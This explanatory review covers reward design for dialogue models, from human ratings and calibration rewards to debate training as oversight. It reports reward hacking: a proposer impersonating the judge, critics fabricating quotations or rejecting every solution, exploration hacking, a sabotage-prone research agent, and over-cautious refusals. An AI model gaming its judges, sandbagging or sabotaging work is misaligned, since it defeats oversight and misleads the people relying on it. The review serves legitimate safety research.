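When the researchers fixed in advance whether the model would ask for help, asking raised accuracy from 75% to 89% on one set of misspelled questions. A model that always asked during training but could not ask during the test scored only 64%, so it had learned to depend on the help. With crowdworkers as teachers, accuracy on questions with a missing fact rose from 31% to 80%. In that task the teacher told the model the answer and repeated the question later, so the gain shows that the model could remember and use a reply, but not that it could judge one. The figures are the best of ten runs.

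*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot designed to learn from ordinary users, who, unlike teachers, do not mark its answers. The chatbot made small talk and estimated from each message how satisfied the user was. If the user seemed content, it stored the message as an example of good conversation. If the user seemed unhappy, for instance by asking "What are you talking about?", it apologised and asked what it should have said. The researchers periodically retrained it on the stored messages and on users' answers to that question.

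The researchers tested the chatbot by having it pick the reply that a person had really given from a list of 20. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% for a version that started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7% to 46.3% for one that started with 131,000. Asking for 20,000 corrections helped about as much as collecting 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the researchers used only replies that seemed to have satisfied the user.

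The users' reactions were also a better sign of mistakes than the chatbot's own uncertainty (F1 scores of 0.84 versus 0.56). Small talk suits this method because people notice an odd reply at once. But someone who asks a factual question because they don't know the answer will seem satisfied with a plausible mistake.

### Rating each reply

By 2022, developers had far larger models and were paying people to rate what the models said. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, each 14 to 30 turns long, and other workers rated whether each response made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. Rating only whether responses made sense was not enough, because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement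 with "Ok" had scored 70% on that measure.

Google did not use reinforcement learning for this. LaMDA learned to predict the ratings, and also whether workers would consider a response unsafe. It wrote several candidate replies, discarded those it rated unsafe and sent the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where P is the predicted probability of each rating.

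Workers also looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found. From these examples, LaMDA learned to draft a reply, send queries to a search tool and revise the draft. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft said that she had inspired Joan Miró, though his career had ended before her first solo exhibitions. The searches found no support for this, and the final reply said instead that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source.

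After this training, known sources supported 73.2% of the responses that made claims about the outside world. Crowdworkers with the same tools did much better. Users normally saw only the final reply, not the exchange that removed the error, so they weren't warned that LaMDA made such errors.

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described the goal as an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Helpfulness included asking relevant follow-up questions when the assistant needed more information, and honesty included calibration, or expressing the right amount of doubt. But the interface usually let users choose between two possible responses to the latest message, which did not directly measure question-asking or calibration.

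Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected their training data in live conversations. At every step, crowdworkers who wanted help chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so their conversations grew more harmful. Bai and colleagues used the second procedure to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

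Preference models trained on these choices supplied the reward. A model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at recognising harmless replies, and the reverse was also true, so the final assistant needed both kinds of data. Anthropic updated its models about once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new versions. The crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers did not focus on honesty, because they expected other techniques to teach it more efficiently than human feedback alone.

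### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Sparrow's developers asked raters for more than an overall preference. Glaese and colleagues started with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it a written example of a good conversation to follow. They then trained it in these steps:

1. The team wrote 23 rules. Among other things, these forbade threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings or opinions.
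2. Each rater received one rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had.
3. In a separate task, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible next turns. When the team was teaching the model to search, two of the four options came from a model that had first searched Google, and raters saw the passage it had found beside the reply.
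4. For each reply with a passage, raters also said whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it.
5. Two kinds of reward model learned from these judgements. One predicted which reply raters would prefer. The other took a conversation and a rule, and predicted the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule.
6. Reinforcement learning trained Sparrow to score well with both. Each episode covered a single statement. Sparrow also played the user, and its statements became the start of later episodes, up to a length of 12 statements.
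7. To answer a real user, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four of them based on search results, and sent the one with the highest combined score.

DeepMind repeated the process with fresh judgements of each improved model.

Separate rules made raters more consistent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people judging the same conversation scored 0.53 when they answered questions about specific harms, but 0.37 when they judged only whether it was harmful in general. Specific rules also directed raters to failures they would otherwise have overlooked, such as financial advice. A general rule still helped find gaps, since at least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted it revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

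The choice among eight replies used the formula

score = eᴾ/(eᴾ + eᴬ) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n),

where P is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score, and each r is the predicted probability that the reply obeys one of the n rules. The first factor is roughly the chance that a rater would prefer the reply to an average one.

Because the second factor is a geometric mean, Sparrow can choose an attractive reply that almost certainly breaks a rule. An average reply that obeys each of 23 rules with probability 0.99 scores 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. Suppose raters would prefer another reply to an average one 70% of the time, but it obeys 22 rules with probability 0.99 and the last with probability 0.01. Its second factor is 0.81, so it scores 0.7 × 0.81, or about 0.57, and Sparrow would send it. A developer who wanted every rule to act as a veto could use the lowest probability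 instead of the mean.

### What Sparrow gained and lost

When Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, raters judged 78% of the answers plausible and supported by that evidence. Reinforcement learning was only part of the reason. Choosing among eight replies instead of two had raised the figure from 68% to 78%. A model that had only learned to imitate well-rated replies reached 76% when it also chose among eight, and the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

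A passage can support a false claim, so the researchers also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true, but added that anyone looking for errors could easily find them.

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training with preference rewards alone had made replies more popular but rule-breaking more common, so the separate rule model was necessary. The training did not help with some rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. They also suspected that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support the medical advice or stereotypes that the rules forbade.

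Training also made some of Sparrow's answers more biased. One test asked about people from different social groups, and some of its questions could not be answered from the text, so the right response was "I don't know". Bias scores run from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer fits it. On the unanswerable questions, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

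Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow guessing in line with the stereotype instead of declining to answer. That would happen if raters tended to prefer some answer to none. Rating single messages is also a poor way to catch the problem, because a biased guess may look reasonable until someone compares it with hundreds of others.

### ChatGPT and the missing question

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said the conversational format let users ask follow-up questions and let the model admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. In one example, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, while InstructGPT, a related model that follows single instructions, wrote that he had been excited to visit.

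To train ChatGPT, people first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI then took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model should ideally ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, but usually guessed what the user meant. It could sometimes ask, as it did in the post's example about faulty code.

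Rating one message at a time helps explain why assistants guess instead of asking for clarification. Suppose someone asks when the clocks go forward without naming a country, and 70% of people who ask this mean the United States while the rest mean Germany. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If raters look only at the next message, giving the American date earns 0.7 on average. Asking "Which country are you in?" earns 0 because it contains no date, although it would lead to the right answer every time.

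Scoring the end of the conversation reverses the order. Asking the question now scores 0.9, even after 0.1 points are deducted for the user's extra effort. It also discourages needless questions. If 95% of people meant the United States, answering immediately would score 0.95, which is higher than the score for asking.

Human raters may give a sensible question some credit, but only if they imagine how the conversation would continue. OpenAI also found that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which puts short questions at a further disadvantage. The 2016 film chatbot avoided this problem because its reward depended on the final answer, so a useful question could gain it more reward than it lost by asking.

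### Rewarding what follows the question

Developers can show a model when to ask questions, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did in 2022 by training GPT-3 on four-turn example dialogues. The weakness of imitation is that the examples reflect someone else's decision about when to ask. OpenAI similarly noted that the ideal answer to a factual question depends on what the model knows rather than what the example's writer knows.

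In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi instead changed how responses are rated. The rating of a clarifying question depends on the answer the model gives after the user replies, so a question that leads to the right answer can be rated higher than an immediate guess.

Developers still have to combine the ratings sensibly. In the clock example, the 70% of people who meant the United States get the right date either way and would probably prefer the quicker reply. If each person casts one vote, the guess wins by 70 to 30, even though it gives the other 30% a wrong date. When building the training data, developers therefore have to average the quality of the answers across the possible meanings, or record that a wrong answer is much worse than a short delay.

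Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to longer exchanges. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes earlier work in which a simulated user answers the model's questions and the model receives a reward. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary question-and-answer tests into conversations with checkpoints, which record whether the model has obtained what it needs. The model earns more reward for right answers and well-aimed questions, and less if it gives its final answer too early. Such penalties let developers adjust how readily a model asks questions, much as the penalty for asking a question did in 2016.

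If the reward for asking questions is too high, the model will ask about things that don't matter. Zhou, Xi and colleagues rewarded the model for avoiding "don't care" replies, which guards against this as long as the simulated users respond like real ones.

A good question also does not help if the model cannot use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separately measures whether a model decides correctly to ask and how well it answers after the reply, and identifies answering as the bottleneck. If a model asks in 90% of the cases where it should, but turns only 60% of the replies into right answers, its questions lead to a right answer in 54% of those cases. Training it to ask in all of them would raise this to 60%, while perfect use of the replies would raise it to 90%.

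### Training a model to say how sure it is

When an assistant is unsure of the facts, it can say how sure it is instead of asking a clarifying question, which wouldn't help. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to give a confidence level, such as 90%, with each answer to an arithmetic problem. In the training examples, this level was the model's own success rate on that type of problem. The stated confidence stayed moderately well calibrated on types of problem that were not in the training data.

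Later training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers to exam questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before the final stage of training, which included RLHF, and much less closely afterwards.

Many developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, typically giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is unsure, because not answering scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that models trained with this reward will be overconfident.

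Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed an alternative in 2025 called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

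q(2p − q).

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, its real chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so the model is also rewarded for becoming more accurate.

### When "I don't know" beats a guess

The table compares the average reward under three rules, each of which gives 0 for "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | Response | Right 1, wrong 0 | Right 1, wrong −3 | RLCR |
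|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Answers, "100% sure" | 0.30 | −1.80 | −0.40 |
| 30% | Answers, "30% sure" | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0.09 |
| 80% | Answers, "100% sure" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80% | Answers, "80% sure" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Either | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a guess is always better than "I don't know", and false confidence costs nothing. Under the second, a model that is 30% likely to be right should decline and one that is 80% likely should answer. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points, answering pays only when

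p > k/(1 + k),

which is 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If it is too high, the model will refuse questions that it would usually get right. OpenAI reported this trade-off in 2022, when training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer.

Under RLCR, "I don't know" scores higher than a guess only when the model's stated confidence is more than twice its real chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses points if it states 90% confidence but gains a little if it states 30%. RLCR therefore teaches a model to guess and state its confidence accurately rather than answer "I don't know."

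*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the two approaches are closely related. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its probability of being right, p, is above a threshold t. A reward of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one matches this preference, because answering earns p − t on average, which is positive only when p is above t. Suppose the model instead states a confidence q and shows its answer only to users whose t is below q. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half the RLCR reward. A single honestly stated confidence can therefore serve both a user who wants any lead at all and one who acts only on near-certainty.

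A logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. If RLCR used natural logarithms in place of the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19 by answering honestly, but could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the Brier score, an honest attempt never averages less than 0, so a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns no more than an honest attempt does on average.

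A sound reward may still fail to change what a model says. This kind of training usually generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model can learn only from confidence values it produces. If it gives eight wrong answers and claims 95% confidence each time, all eight receive the same reward and it learns nothing from them. Training could reinforce a confidence of 30% only if the model sometimes stated it. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer, and trains on both.

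All these rewards require someone to know which answers are right. On questions nobody can check, developers would have to use a judge's verdict instead, and the model would learn to predict that verdict. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a model with a 30% chance of being right has a 76% chance of approval. It would get the highest reward by telling users it is 76% sure.

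## Training models with debate as the reward

Debate training is meant to stop a model from simply learning to win the judge's approval. It adds a second speaker, which earns reward by changing the judge's mind. Most experiments since the 2018 proposal, including those by Elasky and colleagues, used debaters that did not learn from the judge's verdicts.

### The training loop

In most of the 2026 experiments, one model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judges. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used this procedure in August 2026:

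1. The model, as proposer, reasons privately about a mathematics problem and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times. The share of verdicts for the proposer is the proposer's reward, and the critic gets the rest.
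4. A learning algorithm makes the better-rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats with new problems. The judge never changes.

A reward of 0.5 may be good on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs to compare several responses to the same situation. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random, keep the earlier turns fixed, have the model write several versions of that turn, and continue the debate from each version to a verdict. Suppose four critiques of one solution receive rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. Their average is 0.3, so a typical algorithm makes the last critique more likely and the others less likely.

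If a is the share of solutions that are right, and the judge accepts a share c of the right solutions and a share w of the wrong ones, the proposer's average reward is its pass rate,

ac + (1 − a)w.

The critic gains by lowering either c or w. Developers want it to lower only w.

Since only the proposer's first response matters after training, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a critic that lies may still be doing its job if the proposer's solutions improve. Training experiments therefore have to measure the accuracy of both the solutions and the judge.

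### What training has to achieve

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, of UK AISI, sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and then sends back a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims:

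1. Training has taught both debaters to play well, so neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both debaters play this well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. This many errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Rewards that level off show only that training has stopped finding improvements, which does not establish the first claim. A debater might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. One possible check is to keep training the critic against a fixed proposer. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues regard the lack of a reliable check as a major gap in the sketch.

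For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractical procedure in which the debaters produce every possible argument and people judge all of them. Debate must reach the same verdicts by following a single line of argument, which the prover-estimator theorem is meant to guarantee. The full procedure must also lead to the truth, so people's judgements cannot contain large systematic errors. They expect this to be one of the hardest conditions to meet. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which ideas are promising, may also be hard to defend step by step.

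The third claim relies on continued training. The developer would use debates to assess every answer and action while the agent is in use, and would regularly update the model on the results.

The fourth relies on isolating the agent and on an extra check, in which the company uses a research paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate missed a serious flaw 20% of the time and the misses were independent, five debates would all miss it about three times in 10,000. But if the flaw exploited a weakness in the judge, all five might miss it for the same reason.

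Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety case on this basis yet. The training experiments so far provide evidence on parts of the first two claims, namely whether training stabilizes and whether debaters that win more often are right more often.

### The first attempts

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported the first of these experiments at Anthropic. Two copies of a Claude 2 model each wrote one argument about a QuALITY story that the judge could not see. Neither saw the other's argument, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic the models had failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

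On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had become better at using the arguments. This improvement came from training the judge, because each figure averages over debaters of different strengths. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

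In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. An earlier update from NYU's Alignment Research Group reports that such training reduced the judge's Brier score from 0.29, worse than always answering 50%, to 0.17. The training also removed the judge's vulnerability to two tricks in which a debater added certain text to the end of a speech.

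The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the judge, but only they could read the story. They wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in their side. After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when it read the trained model's debates. When the researchers trained a consultant in a similar way, it became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

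Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, with an assigned answer | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing a case for both answers. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have added little, since judges were equally accurate when each side gave only one speech.

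Training against an opponent did change how the models argued, however. The debaters began quoting almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o. Across versions of the debaters, the correlation between success with the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that consultants learned more tricks that worked only on the judge they trained with.

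In both experiments the researchers assigned the answers, so training could teach a model to defend an answer but not to find the right one. In the 2026 experiments, the proposer chose its own answer.

### Better solutions, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. Wells's team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer of its two debate formats, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic criticized it, the proposer replied, and the critic gave a final response. A run of 100 training steps, each with 512 debates, cost about $250.

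The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate produced better solutions than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on the right answers. When the judge was a copy of the original Qwen model, the methods gave similar results, because this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps with the longer format, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, for instance as incomplete or inadequate. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first speech and attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

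The solutions could still improve because the proposer's reward equals w + a(c − w), where a is the share of its solutions that are right, and c and w are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong solutions. Solving more problems therefore raises the reward as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of solutions are right, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, so 84% of its verdicts are correct. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and only 43% of its verdicts are correct. Right solutions are still accepted more often, but the gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25. If it shrank to zero, right solutions would earn no more reward than wrong ones.

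Wells and colleagues ran each method once, and they had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for training without a critic. They attribute the critic's behaviour mainly to the rules, which reward it only for rejections and let it speak last. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

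### Imitating training by choosing among samples

Training changes the proposer and critic together, so it is hard to tell which change affected the result. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, simulated training so that they could adjust each player separately. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer version, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique, bringing the total to more than 52,000 texts per problem. A weaker model acted as the judge.

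The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random from the 50, possibly drawing the same one twice, and submitted the one the judge liked best. If r is a solution's rank, with 50 for the judge's favourite, the chance of submitting it is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10, so raising n simulates training the proposer towards whatever the judge likes. Reversing the ranking in the same formula simulates a critic learning to lower the judge's opinion.

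Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points. On programming problems, it led the judge to approve more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic countered this overfitting to the judge on programming problems and formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply helped further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

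Longer debates use more computation, so the researchers also tested a proposer that had no critic but could reason for longer. Debate still did better than this proposer on programming problems and puzzles, but not on proofs.

Choosing the most effective critiques did not significantly change accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. However, the main tests covered only 28 problems, and the critics could not reason privately. They often alleged several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them by then.

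### A larger experiment on harder mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below this level and soon surpassed it.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
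|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Training on the right answers shows roughly how much the model could learn, so Kenton and colleagues measure debate by how far it closes the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1/4.7 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is sensitive to small changes. The 77.3% comes from a single training run, and if another run reached 78.3%, debate would have closed only 37% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

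Debate also needed more training to reach its peak. Half of each batch trained the critic instead of the proposer, and the researchers had to make each update to the model a quarter of the usual size to keep training stable.

### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

The 72.6% peak makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to find that peak. As training continued, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. A developer without the correct answers would see only the rising approval and could easily train past the peak. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its highest point, so when to stop mattered much less.

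To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With A right solutions accepted, B wrong ones accepted, C wrong ones rejected and D right ones rejected, it equals

(AC − BD)/√((A + B)(A + D)(C + B)(C + D)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61 and the proposer's average reward is 0.72. If the proposer learns to make almost anything convincing, the judge might accept all 70 right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The reward would then rise to 0.97 and the coefficient would fall to 0.27, although the solutions are no better. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

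In the transcripts without a critic, the proposer exploited the judge by writing comments into its solutions as if it were the judge or another participant, using authoritative language, and declaring difficult problems flawed. Within the first 30% of training, the share of its solutions containing such impersonation reached about 90%. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

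With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not develop. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also raised petty objections to the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution.

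The rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, and in one case revealed this by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the usual peak. This is a mild test, since a model that misleads when instructed to may not have a lasting aim of its own.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. This judge became less reliable much faster, but letting the proposer reply to the critic partly made up for it. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. However, the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations, and the proposer answered in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct.

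Finally, the researchers tested earlier and later versions of the proposer and critic against each other. The proposer stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%, and the two did not keep cycling through the same strategies. Training had apparently stabilized, as the first claim in the safety case requires, but the players may not have found their best strategies.

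A separate test suggests that the critic could learn to recognise many errors but struggled to learn how to persuade the judge of them. It learned reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, but made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right label. This may be because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

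### Why the critic took over in one experiment and not the other

The DeepMind critic also hacked the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The main experiment therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

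Wells's critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, very roughly 550 words, and had two turns in the longer format. The difference in length is the best-supported explanation for the different results, because the critic in the DeepMind team's own experiment took over when it had no length limit.

Kenton and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, so the researchers limited how much it could write to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind problems were hard enough without a limit, so the proposer had more to gain from better mathematics and the critic had more real errors to find. The DeepMind models were also stronger, and Llama 3.1 8B may have been especially easy to sway with emotive language. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

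Word limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words. For example, a proof might introduce a quantity that could be negative and, several steps later, use a result that holds only for positive numbers. The critic would have to identify both steps, explain how they conflict and show that the conflict changes the answer. If it can't do this within the limit, the judge may accept the wrong solution, and training will then reward that solution.

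In theory, short critiques are less of a problem when a debate has many rounds, as in the disputed sum, where each objection only has to name one half. The DeepMind debates had one critique and at most one reply, so the critic had to make its whole case at once. Kenton and colleagues hope to find other ways to balance the two sides, such as using a stronger judge or different rules.

### Whether the critic itself needs training

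Gould's results suggest that an untrained critic may be enough, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic worked about as well as training without one, or worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

One possible explanation is that, over thousands of debates, a proposer can learn which errors a fixed critic always misses. Choosing the best of several solutions to one problem cannot reveal this, because the proposer carries nothing over to the next problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and suggests that training the critic may matter only once the proposer has started to exploit an untrained one.

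A trained critic is more clearly useful when something other than persuasion decides whether its objection is valid. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short biographies and a critic named one claim in each that was probably false. An automatic checker compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned a reward if the claim was false, and the writer earned one otherwise, so the critic gained nothing by inventing an objection.

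This method scored 0.889 for factual accuracy on eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every claim. The method used 76,800 checks instead of about 439,000. Wu and colleagues also found that trained critics worked better than fixed ones. Their method requires a reliable way to settle each objection, which developers lack on the hardest questions. It could still help when nobody can check a task as a whole but someone can check individual claims within it.

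### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Based on their theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended giving the two debaters different roles, prover and estimator, and updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, followed this advice with small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters. The models debated claims about QuALITY stories, and at the end of each debate a stronger model judged the remaining claim several times and took a majority vote. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth round.

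The models did not learn to debate well. Guan and Hou matched the failures to the theory's assumptions:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives calibrated probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without steady improvement |
| The prover splits claims into stable subclaims | The subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Each player adapts to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
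| The final judgements are reliable | They were noisy, so the rewards had little connection to correctness |

These problems made each other worse. A subclaim with no clear connection to the story is hard to judge, which makes the rewards noisier and gives both players less to learn from. In one printed debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the story.

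Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not necessarily lead to strategies that models can learn, and that model size does not fully explain the problem. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Training barely changed the prover, so the results do not show how a capable prover would respond to the rewards. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters did no better, but the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The debates were also too shallow to produce the obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to prevent.

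### Tasks without known answers

Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find persuasive errors harder to recognise on tasks without checkable answers, such as open-ended research or summarising very long documents. A judge can repeat a calculation in a mathematics problem, but when deciding whether a research plan is promising, it may have little evidence beyond how convincing each side sounds.

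Mathematics may in one respect be a harder test than reviewing scientific papers. The DeepMind judge ruled only on the final answer, and a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. A critic that found a mistake therefore also had to show that it affected the answer, which could mean solving the whole problem. In a paper review, a serious flaw in the reasoning would count against the paper even if its conclusion were correct.

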